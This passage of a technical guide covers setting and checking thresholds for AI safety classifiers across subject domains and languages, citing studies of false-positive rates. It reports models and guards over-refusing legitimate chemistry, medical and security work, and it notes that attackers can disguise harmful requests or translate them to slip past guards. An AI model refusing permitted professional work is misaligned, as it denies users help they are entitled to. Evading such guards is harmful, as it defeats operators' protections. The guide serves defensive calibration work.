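| Graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA | 26.05% |

The WildChat test used 1,000 conversations that a language model had classified as about chemistry. The guard blocked 3.4% of them, with a 95% interval of about 2.4% to 4.7%, so it clearly blocked chemistry at a higher rate than general traffic. Some of those blocks may have been correct, because the published filter checked only the subject, not whether the request was harmless.

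Sharma and colleagues suggest that the guard performed poorly on GPQA because it wasn't good enough at chemistry. To test this, they trained classifiers of several sizes and compared them at thresholds that gave the same robustness to jailbreaks. Larger classifiers generally had lower false-positive rates on both sets of exam questions. However, robustness in this comparison was only 20%, whereas the finished guard stopped over 95% of jailbreaks in its main test. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a larger classifier would reduce the 26% false-positive rate at a practical threshold.

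Exam questions are also an imperfect substitute for the questions people ask at work. The GPQA rate is nearly eight times the rate on WildChat chemistry, but most people who ask a chatbot about chemistry are not research chemists, so neither rate measures how often the guard would interrupt a research chemist. Exam questions can also make a guard look too permissive, as they did for Fable 5 on computer security in June.

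One reason for such differences is that work requests often come with documents. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, when answering questions using retrieved text, refused far more benign questions if more of the retrieved passages were harmful. A security analyst's question about an attached malware report could be refused for the same reason, and testing with an exam question with no documents attached would not reveal this.

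### Medicine

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested four guards on 1,100 harmful medical queries (on topics such as covert poisoning and lethal doses) and on 1,000 benign questions from the US medical licensing exam.

| Guard | Harmful queries blocked, of 1,100 | Benign questions blocked, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1,085 | 74 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 1,063 | 38 |
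| ShieldGemma 2B | 1,044 | 53 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 506 | 2 |

The false-positive rates are rough. These counts come from the main results, but the appendix gives 64 wrongly blocked questions for Llama Guard and a rate of 1.3% for ShieldGemma, about a quarter of the rate in the table. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The benefit of blocking depended on the model the guard protected. Llama 3.1 8B on its own gave unsafe answers to only 1.6% of the harmful queries. Llama Guard reduced that to 0.1%, but it also blocked 7.4% of the exam questions.

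Errors can also cluster within a specialty. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations, and two of them returned refusals with no text. Claude Opus 5 refused 10 conversations, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and clinicians' requests about patient care. Claude Fable 5 refused 3, all related to neurodegeneration. Opus 5 would probably refuse a psychiatrist who asks about medication all day more often than its average rate of 1.6%.

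### Finance, software and security

A guard with few false positives in one domain can have many in another. In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards in eight domains, including social media, finance, law and code. They used language models to write items that break rules from real policies, then to rewrite those items as safe ones on the same topics.

For finance as a whole, they report recall and F1. Because about half the items are safe, one can work out the approximate false-positive rate:

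false-positive rate = 2 × recall / F1 − recall − 1

| Guard | False-positive rate, YouTube's rules | False-positive rate, finance (calculated) | Recall, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 4.5% | about 74% | 83% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.7% | about 49% | 49% |
| WildGuard | 43% | about 1% | 77% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 56% | about 4% | 86% |

A bank that chose a guard by its results on YouTube's rules would pick one of the two Llama Guards, which are the worst of the four on finance. Llama Guard 3 flagged safe and unsafe finance items about equally often, so it did no better than chance. Llama Guard 2 may do poorly partly because its default policy lists specialised financial, medical and legal advice as unsafe content.

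All the safe items are hard negatives, so these rates are probably much higher than a bank would see on ordinary traffic. The reversal between the two domains is more informative than the rates.

Requests also vary widely within software work. *SkillShield* (2026) tested defences for coding agents on 731 benign software-engineering tasks. Five existing defences caused no safety refusals with any of six language models. *SkillShield*'s own defence adds security rules to the prompt, and most versions caused almost none. But with one set of rules drawn from earlier failures, a Qwen3 model refused 16.3% of the tasks, apparently because the rules described broad warning signs that also appear in ordinary tasks.

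Language models refuse some kinds of legitimate security work much more often than others. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three language models refused 12.2% of these legitimate requests, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was 43.8% for hardening systems against attack, 34.3% for analysing malware, and zero for analysing logs. The refusals came from 2024 models themselves, not from a separate safety classifier, so the rates may not apply to current products. The differences between tasks still show that "cybersecurity" can be too broad a category for measuring errors.

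### Ordinary and hard benign requests

The false-positive rate also depends on how closely the benign requests resemble harmful ones. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested three guards on 100 harmful, 100 hard benign and 100 ordinary benign prompts. The table shows how many of each kind the guards blocked when the prompts were plain text.

| Guard | Harmful | Hard benign | Ordinary benign |
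|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 99 | 76 | 14 |

WildGuard separates harmful prompts from ordinary ones fairly well, but it also blocks most of the hard benign prompts. A product for toxicologists would probably receive more requests like those in the middle column than a general chatbot would.

With 100 prompts per cell, Llama Guard's block rate on the ordinary prompts could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%. The ordinary prompts come from OR-Bench, whose prompts generally sound suspicious, so all three guards may block a smaller share of everyday requests.

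Published false-refusal rates sometimes include refusals by the model behind the guard. For a system with an 8-billion-parameter guard, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) reports a rate of 26% (95% interval 18% to 35%) on 100 benign prompts matched to harmful ones, and 35% (30% to 40%) on 400 OR-Bench prompts. But the model alone refused 8% of the first set and 16% of the second. The guard added 18 percentage points on the first set and 19 on the second, so most of the difference between the sets came from the model. An operator choosing a guard's threshold should count the guard's blocks separately from the model's refusals.

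### Matched harmful and harmless requests

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested whether probes can distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic. In one such pair, a user might request help adapting a malicious program for an attack, while another might request help analysing it after a break-in. Language models wrote the candidate pairs, which Schwarz reviewed by hand. He kept 450, divided into four groups, with 70 pairs in the main group.

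Schwarz trained a probe for each of five open models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Schwarz set each probe's threshold low enough to catch about 95% of another 100 AdvBench requests, then applied the probes and thresholds, unchanged, to new requests.

| Test | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful) and XSTest (harmless) | 94% to 98% | 0% to 1.2% |
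| The 70 matched pairs | 94% to 100% | 69% to 99% |

On the matched pairs, the worst two of these probes blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. An operator who checked the probes only on XSTest would miss this problem, because they block almost no legitimate requests there.

The probes scored the harmful request higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of matched pairs. But a harmless request about one topic could easily score higher than a harmful request about another, so no single threshold worked well. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using other matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for flagging every request or none.

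Changing the type of classifier didn't solve the problem. Three other types, trained on the same data, flagged 0% to 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Better training data helped much more. For the three models Schwarz tested this way, classifiers trained on matched pairs had an average error of 4% to 11% on held-out pairs. They also ranked requests well in two of the other groups, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98. The activations therefore contained the information needed to separate the requests, but the original probes had not learned to use it.

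These results are from simple probes trained on 200 requests, and a production guard may do much better. The pairs are synthetic. One person assigned the labels, although an AI judge that didn't see those labels agreed on 94% of the requests. Classifiers that used only words or short strings of letters also did well after training on matched pairs, so some of the improvement may come from quirks in how the language models wrote the pairs.

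### Testing whether label shift holds

An operator can check separately in each domain whether harmful and benign requests keep their score distributions, as label shift requires.

1. Collect benign requests from the domain, preferably from the product's own traffic. If harm is rare, a random sample is nearly all benign, and reviewers can remove the harmful requests they find among the highest scores.
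2. Score them with the guard and compare the results with the benign scores in the calibration set.
3. Calculate the share above the threshold, with a confidence interval.
4. Repeat the comparison with harmful requests from the domain, written by specialists if the traffic contains too few.

In Schwarz's study, the second step would have revealed the problem immediately, because for all five probes, the middle 80% of scores for the harmless matched requests lay entirely above the middle 80% for XSTest.

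The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common statistical check, can miss smaller shifts. It measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and with 3,000 requests in each sample, it detects only gaps larger than about 3.5 percentage points. If a guard's false-positive rate rose from 0.05% to 0.5%, the test could easily miss the change, even though false blocks would be ten times as common. The operator should therefore directly compare the shares of requests that score above the threshold.

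A few hundred requests are enough to detect a high error rate. If the guard flags 15 of 300 benign requests from chemists, its false-positive rate for chemists is probably between 3.1% and 8.1%, which rules out 0.1%. Confirming a rate as low as 0.1% takes far more requests. An operator who checks many domains should retest the worst ones on new requests, because some will look bad by chance.

Matching benign scores support only half of the assumption. The guard might still miss more harmful requests in that domain, for example because they use technical terms it doesn't recognise.

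### When a domain threshold helps

Whether a higher threshold for one domain costs much recall depends on the scores of the domain's harmful requests.

In this invented example, scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. For general requests, benign scores centre on 0 and harmful ones on 5. In chemistry, both centres are 2 points higher. In security, only the benign centre is 2 points higher.

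| Domain | Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 3.1 | 0.1% | 97% |
| Chemistry | 3.1 | 14% | nearly 100% |
| Chemistry | 5.1 | 0.1% | 97% |
| Security | 3.1 | 14% | 97% |
| Security | 5.1 | 0.1% | 46% |

In chemistry, the higher threshold fixes the problem, because harmful and benign scores are as far apart as they are for general requests. In security, the scores overlap more, so the higher threshold reduces false positives but misses more harmful requests. The benign scores are identical in the two domains, so an operator with only benign requests couldn't tell whether the higher threshold would cause more misses.

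The higher threshold in security may still be worthwhile. At a base rate of 0.1%, it is better unless a miss is worse than about 263 false blocks. If 1% of security requests are harmful, that number falls to about 26. The operator therefore needs an estimate of each domain's base rate as well as its error rates.

If the system picks a domain threshold by classifying the text of each request, an attacker can also make a harmful request look like security work to get a more lenient threshold. Setting the threshold by product or account type is safer.

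### Choosing between a threshold, retraining, a policy change and verified access

To choose a remedy, reviewers can read a sample of the domain's flagged benign requests alongside harmful requests with similar scores.

| What the reviewers find | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| Most of the domain's harmful requests score well above its benign ones | Domain threshold |
| The scores overlap, but reviewers can tell the requests apart from the text | Retrain the guard |
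| The policy forbids work that the operator wants to allow | Change the policy, then retrain if necessary |
| The same text could come from a professional or an attacker | Verified access |

The most useful examples for retraining are probably matched requests from the domain, as in Schwarz's study. Sharma and colleagues took a similar approach in preliminary experiments. They identified harmless topics that a classifier blocked too often, added them to its written rules and training data, and got fewer false positives. In a separate test, they removed all the training data generated from the harmless rules, and a classifier stopped a much smaller share of jailbreaks at a fixed false-positive rate. Examples of permitted chemistry can therefore improve recall as well as reduce false blocks.

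Verified access has to rely on more than what users write about themselves. In the competition data, the models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, such as a statement that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. Differences between the requests could explain part of that gap, but when Campbell and colleagues removed the statements from the same requests, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. A guard that accepted such statements as proof would instead allow harmful requests, because attackers can write them too. The operator can check a user's identity and employer outside the conversation and record the result on the account, so that the system can use it to choose a threshold or policy.

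## Checking error rates in each language

A guard's error rates can vary by language as much as by subject. A threshold set on English prompts may block more harmless requests in Turkish than in English, or miss more harmful ones in Swahili. Overall rates can hide these differences. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), which draws lessons from a widely used toxicity classifier, therefore recommends validating and reporting performance separately for every supported language.

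### Why scores change with the language

Many guards learn mostly from English examples. *MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) lists WildGuard's training data as about 87,000 examples, all in English. Such a guard can still work in other languages because the language model it is built on learned from text in many languages. How well it works depends heavily on that model. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models that, like Jev, return a probability for each possible answer. In Tamil, the eight built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 percentage points of accuracy compared with English, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7.

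Tokenisation can also change scores, because some probes are sensitive to prompt length. One Gemini probe, for example, wrongly flagged 82% of long ordinary prompts. A tokeniser built mainly on English text splits words in many other languages into more pieces, so an Amharic request may have several times as many tokens as its English translation.

Many people also mix languages in one message, or write a language in an unusual script. A guard's training data may contain little text like this, even if the guard handles each language well on its own.

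Some harms are specific to a place. A request may refer to a local ethnic conflict or use slang that outsiders don't know, and local law may forbid something that the guard's policy doesn't mention. If the policy doesn't cover a harm, there is no reason to expect the guard to give it a high score in any language.

Error rates can be higher in English than in other languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, sent harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations of chatbot models. For 22 of the configurations, English had the highest rate of unsafe answers. The study measured the models' own refusals, not a guard's errors, but it is still a reason to measure those errors in each language instead of assuming they are higher in rarer languages.

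### Translated test data

The easiest way to test a guard in another language is to translate an English benchmark, but this can make the guard look better than it is. Du and colleagues gave their models the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a language model's translation.

| Test | English | Language model's translation | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 98.8% | 97.7% | 94.1% |
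| XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 91.2% | 87.1% | 81.2% |

On Belebele, the loss is 4.7 points with human translations and 1.1 with machine translations. Du and colleagues suggest that a language model's translation stays closer to the English original, which makes it easier for other models. Neither test is about safety, but a translated safety benchmark could have the same problem.

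Bad translations cause a different error. If a translation removes the harmful part of a prompt, a guard that correctly allows the translated prompt appears to have missed an attack. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found severe mistranslations among the prompts with the most unusual results.

### Shifted scores and weaker discrimination

A change of language can shift all of a classifier's scores by the same amount, or it can make the scores of harmful and benign requests overlap more. A new threshold can correct the shift but not the added overlap, as with the chemistry and security requests in the previous section.

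In this invented example, scores again follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In English, benign scores centre on 0 and harmful ones on 5. In language A, both centres are 1 point lower. In language B, benign scores centre on 0.5 and harmful ones on 4.

| Language | Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.1 | 0.1% | 97% |
| A | 3.1 | 0.002% | 82% |
| A | 2.1 | 0.1% | 97% |
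| B | 3.1 | 0.5% | 82% |
| B | 3.6 | 0.1% | 66% |
| B | 2.1 | 5.5% | 97% |

At the English threshold, recall is 82% in both languages A and B, so the operator has to compare recall at the same false-positive rate to tell which problem the guard has. AUROC also separates the two cases, but the difference can look trivial. AUROC is 0.9998 in English and language A and 0.993 in language B, even though recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate is 31 points lower in B.

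A threshold set on English data can let through more errors in other languages. Du and colleagues set a confidence threshold for each model so that 95% of the English answers above it were correct. With the same thresholds, an average of 92.6% of accepted answers were correct in 13 other languages, and 90.0% in Tamil. The models' confidence fell only about half as much as their accuracy.

New thresholds for each language restored 95% accuracy, but fewer answers met them outside English. In English, 85% of answers did, compared with 73% on average in the other languages and 60% in Tamil. The models' confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.895 to 0.853 in Tamil. These thresholds apply to a model's confidence in its answer across many tasks, so the effects may differ in size for harm scores.

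The new thresholds, set with only 200 labelled items per language, gave 94.7% accuracy on other items, close to the 95% target. This is encouraging for a 5% error rate, but a false-positive cap of 0.1% requires thousands of benign requests.

### LinguaGuardBench

The most carefully controlled test of language is LinguaGuardBench, from *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026). It covers guards that check an AI agent's actions. Before the agent sends an email or makes a payment, the guard reads the user's request and the agent's work so far, then allows or blocks the action. The benchmark tests whether the language of the request changes that decision.

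Demirkiran and Ernstberger started with 1,220 labelled steps, 868 safe and 352 unsafe, from agents doing banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The steps came from only 58 user instructions. The researchers translated each instruction into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic and kept everything else the same, including the proposed action and its label. If the guard's verdict on a step changes between languages, the cause is therefore either the translation or noise in the guard.

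The test included a placebo that changed only the spaces in the English instruction, to measure the noise. It also included six English rewordings of the instructions. It covered 19 guards, though not every guard ran in every language. Guards accessed through a cloud provider's interface ran three times in each condition.

Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation changed more verdicts than the placebo, which was rewording in English. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points for French, 2.1 for German, 3.1 for Turkish, 4.2 for Swahili and 4.4 for Amharic. Translation had the larger effect on every guard whose verdicts changed at all.

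The table shows some of the largest harmful shifts.

| Guard | Parameters | Measure | English request | Translated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 | 30B | Benign steps blocked | 33.8% | 38.8% (Amharic) |
| Gemma 4 | 12B | Benign steps blocked | 30.3% | 33.1% (Amharic) |
| TS-Guard | 7.6B | Benign steps blocked | 7.1% | 10.7% (German) |
| Nemotron Nano | 9B | Unsafe steps blocked | 54.0% | 46.6% (Amharic) |
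| Safiron | 8B | Unsafe steps blocked | 41.2% | 37.8% (Turkish) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 9B | Unsafe steps blocked | 86.4% | 83.3% (Swahili) |

Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more benign steps, by up to 5.0 points. Every statistically significant loss of recall was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest loss was 7.4 points. Size is only a rough guide to the type of error. TS-Guard is small but mostly blocked more benign steps, and Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, blocked slightly fewer. Error rates for frontier guards changed by about one point at most.

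The four guards built to judge agents were, as a group, the most sensitive to a change of language. One of them, ShieldAgent, did better outside English, blocking 44% of benign steps in English and 4 to 8 percentage points fewer in the other languages, with no significant loss of recall.

A few instructions accounted for much of the increase in blocked steps. TS-Guard blocked 12% of the 26 steps in a request for a highly rated hotel in Paris when the request was in English, and 92% when it was in Turkish. Long lists of tasks caused similar increases for several guards. An average shift of a few points can therefore mean that some tasks become almost impossible in one language while the rest are unaffected.

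This clustering also makes the results less certain. Demirkiran and Ernstberger calculated their intervals by resampling the 589 agent runs, although they translated only 58 instructions, and they acknowledge that the intervals are probably too narrow. No author reads Swahili or Amharic, so they relied on language models and back-translation to check those translations.

The stability of the best guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, may be weak evidence that it understands other languages. With the user's request removed entirely, it gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons on the original steps. The record of the agent's work already contained the information it needed. A guard on chatbot requests has no such record, so the result may not apply there.

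Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest per-language thresholds and translation before scoring as possible remedies for overblocking, but tested neither. Sixteen of the 19 guards used a prompt that allows only three scores (0, 0.5 and 1), which leaves only two useful thresholds to choose from. Moving from the lower threshold to the higher one made some guards more sensitive to language. For Nemotron 3.5, the average share of verdicts that changed with language, beyond the placebo, rose from 2.2% to 5.7%. An operator who wants a threshold for each language needs a guard with finer scores, such as those from token logits.

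### Guards on messages and prompts

Studies of content guards less often isolate the effect of language, and many report only F1. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guards in ten African languages on prompts that native speakers had labelled safe or unsafe. Nearly half of the guards had an F1 of 53.1% or less. About half of the prompts were unsafe, so random guessing would score about 50%. These scores are strong evidence that many guards are unsuitable for these languages, but F1 doesn't show whether they miss harmful prompts or block safe ones.

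F1 is sometimes enough to calculate recall. The MultiJail benchmark contains only harmful prompts, so precision on it is always 100% and recall is F1 / (2 − F1). Yang and colleagues report that WildGuard's F1 on MultiJail is 74.8% for the languages in their own training data, which include English, and 50.8% for three others. WildGuard's recall is therefore about 60% for the first group and 34% for the second. Llama Guard 3's recall differs less between the two groups, at about 65% and 60%.

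Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, reports both error rates for a commercial system that screens messages for fraud, gambling harm and bullying. The test compares English with Ukrainian, Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian) and other mixed text. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Text | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.6% (86.1–90.7%) | 1.3% (0.7–2.4%) |
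| Ukrainian, written directly | 92.6% (87.8–95.6%) | 4.3% (2.1–8.7%) |
| Ukrainian, translated from English | 94.1% (88.3–97.1%) | 0.8% (0.1–4.6%) |
| Surzhyk | 97.9% (89.1–99.6%) | 0% (0–7.6%) |
| Ukrainian and English mixed | 100% (91.6–100%) | 2.3% (0.4–12.1%) |
| Ukrainian in Latin letters | 97.6% (87.7–99.6%) | 0% (0–8.6%) |

The system didn't miss more harm in Ukrainian than in English, but it may flag more harmless messages. All seven false positives in the directly written Ukrainian were messages that the test's creators had made harmless by minimally editing harmful ones. The system flagged 7 of 36 such messages in Ukrainian and 3 of 111 in English. It flagged none of the 12 that were translations, so a test using only translated text would not have revealed the problem. For mixed text, the samples are too small to rule out a false-positive rate several times the English one. All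 the messages are synthetic, and a software company commissioned the study.

For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) took rules from 17 regional AI laws and policy documents and used language models to write test prompts directly in each source's language, without translation. The table pools results from 13 language settings. The disguised prompts hide a violation in official-sounding wording, and their safe counterparts mention the same harmful subjects for a legitimate purpose.

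| Guard | Recall, plain prompts | False-positive rate, plain prompts | Recall, disguised prompts | False-positive rate, disguised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 94% | 27% | 72% | 0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 22% | 21% | 2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

gpt-oss-safeguard had an advantage because Zhao and colleagues gave it the rule that each prompt might break. The other three guards in the table applied their own policies, which may not forbid everything that a regional rule does. Their low recall is therefore partly a mismatch of policy, which requires a new policy or retraining instead of a new threshold. The pooled figures also don't show how any guard's errors differ between, say, Korean and English.

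### One threshold, equal false-positive rates or equal precision

Once the operator knows the error rates for each language, it has to decide what to make equal across languages. A single threshold on the raw score is simple, but it may block a larger share of harmless requests in some languages than in others. Setting a threshold for each language can equalise the false-positive rate, so that a harmless request is equally likely to be blocked in any language. Alternatively, it can equalise precision, so that a flagged request is equally likely to be harmful in any language.

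These aims conflict when base rates differ. Suppose a guard has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate in two languages.

| | Language C | Language D |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Harmful requests caught, per million requests | 900 | 9,000 |
| Benign requests blocked, per million requests | 999 | 990 |
| Precision | 47% | 90% |

The guard has the same false-positive rate in both languages, but more than half of its flags in C are wrong. To reach 90% precision in C at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.01%. A higher threshold might achieve that, but it would probably miss more harmful requests. Lowering the threshold in D until precision fell to 47% would raise D's false-positive rate to at least 1%, so benign users of D would be at least ten times as likely as benign users of C to have a request blocked.

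Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that this conflict is unavoidable for imperfect classifiers. If two groups have different base rates, a classifier with equal precision in both can't also have equal false-positive rates and equal recall. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores in 2016. If scores are calibrated within each group, the two groups can have the same average score for harmful items and the same average score for benign items only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Both results arose from a debate about scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend.

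To minimise expected cost, the operator would instead calibrate the scores in each language and block every request above the same probability of harm. The language with a higher share of harmful requests then gets a lower threshold on the original score, so its benign users have more requests blocked because of what other speakers of that language send.

For automatic blocking, equal false-positive rates across languages are usually a better starting point than equal precision. They protect benign users directly, and the operator can measure them without relying on an estimate of each language's base rate, which false positives can inflate, just as they can for a specialist subject. Precision matters more when people review the flags, because it determines how much of their work is wasted.

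Equal false-positive rates can still leave one language with poor recall, as in language B above. Attackers can translate their requests into that language, so the operator should also check the lowest recall across languages. If no threshold makes both error rates acceptable, the guard needs retraining or a stronger second stage.

### Languages with little traffic

An operator may have millions of English requests and only a few hundred in Igbo. The following procedure makes efficient use of a small sample.

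1. Collect benign requests that native speakers wrote, preferably from the product's own traffic. Keep mixed-language text and unusual scripts as separate groups, because an average over a whole language can hide errors in them. A sudden rise in such traffic also deserves an alarm.

2. Calculate the false-positive rate with its interval, which is wide for a small sample. If the guard flags 3 of 300 benign requests, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%.

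3. Pool related languages. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, grouped 100 languages into eight clusters, based on how a multilingual text model represents the same prompts in each language. They then trained a guard on 13 languages from these clusters so that it would also work in the others. The clusters are a reasonable first guess at which languages to pool, but another guard may treat two languages from one cluster differently, so the operator should compare their benign scores first.

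4. Combine the language's own data with the pooled rate:

estimated rate = (flagged benign requests + w × pooled rate) / (benign requests + w)

Here w is the weight given to the pooled rate, measured in requests. If a language has 3 flags in 300 requests, the pooled rate is 0.2% and w = 1,000, the estimate is about 0.4%. The language's own data gets more weight as its sample grows. If rates vary widely within the group, w should be smaller.

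5. Test whether translating requests into English before scoring gives better error rates. Translation lets the operator use the guard's strongest language, but it can lose the meaning that makes a request harmful. *X-Guard* (2025), which describes a guard with a translation stage, reports difficulty with slang, idioms and cultural context. Blocking a request if either the original or the translation scores too high catches more harm, but the false-positive rate can be as high as the two separate rates added together.

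6. Have speakers of the language review a sample of flagged requests and another of unflagged ones. Language models can help sort them, but *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) concludes that human oversight remains necessary, especially for subtle harms.

7. Use a separate threshold if the language has enough data, the group's threshold if it doesn't, and the general threshold only as a last resort. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a similar system for detecting toxicity that translation software adds to a text. It uses non-toxic sentences by professional writers to set a threshold for each pair of languages, at a false-positive rate of about 5%, and falls back on a general threshold for pairs without such data.

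Until a language has enough data, the operator can send flagged requests in that language to reviewers who speak it instead of refusing them. If there are no such reviewers, the operator can send the requests to a weaker model.

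## Recalibrating for each deployment and after each change

A threshold suits one guard, one policy and one population of requests. If any of these changes, the error rates can change even if the threshold stays the same. Each new deployment therefore needs its own threshold, and existing thresholds need to be checked after every change.

### The procedure for a new deployment

1. Run the guard in a shadow deployment, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers in its Bedrock Guardrails product as "detect mode". AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends using it to look for errors and adjust the settings before deployment. The trial should cover weekdays, weekends and regular peaks, and use the same input format as the final system. 0DIN's *Calibrating SusFactor for Your Traffic*, a guide to a guard against jailbreaks and prompt injection, shows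 why the format matters. The guide's example code for self-hosting cuts prompts off at 512 tokens, while the hosted version splits long prompts and scores each part, so the same long prompt can get two different scores.

2. Build a trusted benign sample. Draw requests at random from the shadow traffic, across many days and accounts, and have reviewers remove the harmful ones, starting with the highest scores. Keep the text as well as the scores, because later versions of the guard will have to score the same requests. Protect the sample from tampering, since anyone who can add or change requests in it can move the threshold. Public data is a poor substitute, partly because the guard may have trained on it. SusFactor, for example, trained on WildChat, so its false-positive rate on WildChat would probably look too low.

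3. Build a labelled harmful set from confirmed attacks in the traffic, known jailbreaks and prompts that specialists write for each type of harm. Keep it out of the guard's training data, and measure recall separately for each type.

4. Choose a provisional threshold by weighing the two kinds of error or capping one of them. Check it in each domain and language, and write down the flag rate, false-positive rate and recall to expect after release.

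5. Release the guard in stages, for example to 1% of accounts, then 10%, then all of them. A shadow deployment can't show what people do after a block. Users may retry, attackers may rephrase, and an AI agent may repeat a blocked step many times. Decide in advance what would stop the release, such as a flag rate twice as high as in the shadow deployment.

6. Review samples of flagged and unflagged requests. The flagged sample gives the precision and shows which legitimate requests the guard blocks. The unflagged sample shows what it misses, and should include more requests from just below the threshold, with weights to correct for that.

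7. Write a record of the threshold and the evidence for it.

8. Repeat the relevant steps when the guard, the model it reads, the policy, the input format or the users change. Also repeat them when the flag rate moves unexpectedly, and about every three months even if nothing seems to have changed.

Here is an example of a record, with invented numbers.

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Guard and protected model | Exact versions of both |
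| Policy | Version 3, with reviewers' rules for unclear cases |
| Input format | Last user message, cut off at 4,000 tokens |
| Threshold | 0.993 on the raw score |
| Target | False-positive rate of at most 0.1% |
| Benign sample | 30,000 requests from 40 days, 20 flagged |
| Harmful set | 400 requests, 280 flagged (recall of 65% to 74%) |
| Base rate | 0.1% (0.05% to 0.18%) |
| Expected flag rate | 0.14% |
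| Owner and next check | A named person and a date |

The expected flag rate makes the record useful from day to day because it can be compared with the observed rate. It follows from the other entries. If harmful requests are 0.1% of traffic, and the guard flags 70% of them and 0.067% of benign requests, it should flag about 0.14% of all traffic. If it flags 0.5% in the first week, at least one entry is wrong or out of date.

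### What a small deployment can borrow

A product with 100 requests a day can't measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% in a reasonable time. Under the planning rule in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026), estimating that rate to within about 25% takes 64,000 benign samples, which the product would need almost two years to collect. Its operator has to use a threshold based on pooled data and check against the product's own requests that the threshold isn't badly wrong.

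The guard's supplier is well placed to pool data. Berlin, of Cisco AI Defense, describes a method that gives scores a fixed meaning. At each release, the supplier scores a large benign sample with the new model and converts the raw scores to a scale on which thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 always correspond to false-positive rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, respectively. A customer who blocks at 0.5 can keep that setting after an update, even if the corresponding raw score has changed.

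Berlin tested the method on credit card fraud. The conversion, fitted on 59,706 legitimate transactions, gave a false-positive rate of 0.1005% on 139,315 others when the target was 0.1%. At a target of 0.01%, it gave 0.0093%, or 13 transactions. Both rates are close to their targets, but the two samples came from the same dataset. A customer's benign requests may be very different from those in the guard supplier's pool, and then the same threshold gives that customer a different false-positive rate.

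Even a small product has enough traffic to reveal a large difference in the false-positive rate. With about 3,000 requests a month, a rate of 0.1% would produce about three false positives. If reviewers find 10, the true rate is probably between 0.16% and 0.61%, and the borrowed threshold is too low. Reviewers only have to read the flagged requests, so this takes little work. If the guard flags nothing, the false-positive rate is probably below 0.1%, although recall could be poor.

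Small operators can also share harmful examples, which are too rare for each to collect alone. Many jailbreaks work on more than one product, so examples from one are often useful to another if both policies forbid the request. Base rates transfer much less well because they depend on who uses each product and for what.

### What operators can adjust

The controls differ between guards, and some allow only a few operating points.

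| Guard | What the operator sets | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| SusFactor | Threshold on a raw score | Many in principle, but most scores are near 0 or 1 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Threshold on a score for each category | Many |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Filter strength for each category | None, low, medium or high |
| Qwen3Guard | Strict or loose mode | Two |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text of the policy | Unlimited, but with no simple order from lenient to strict |

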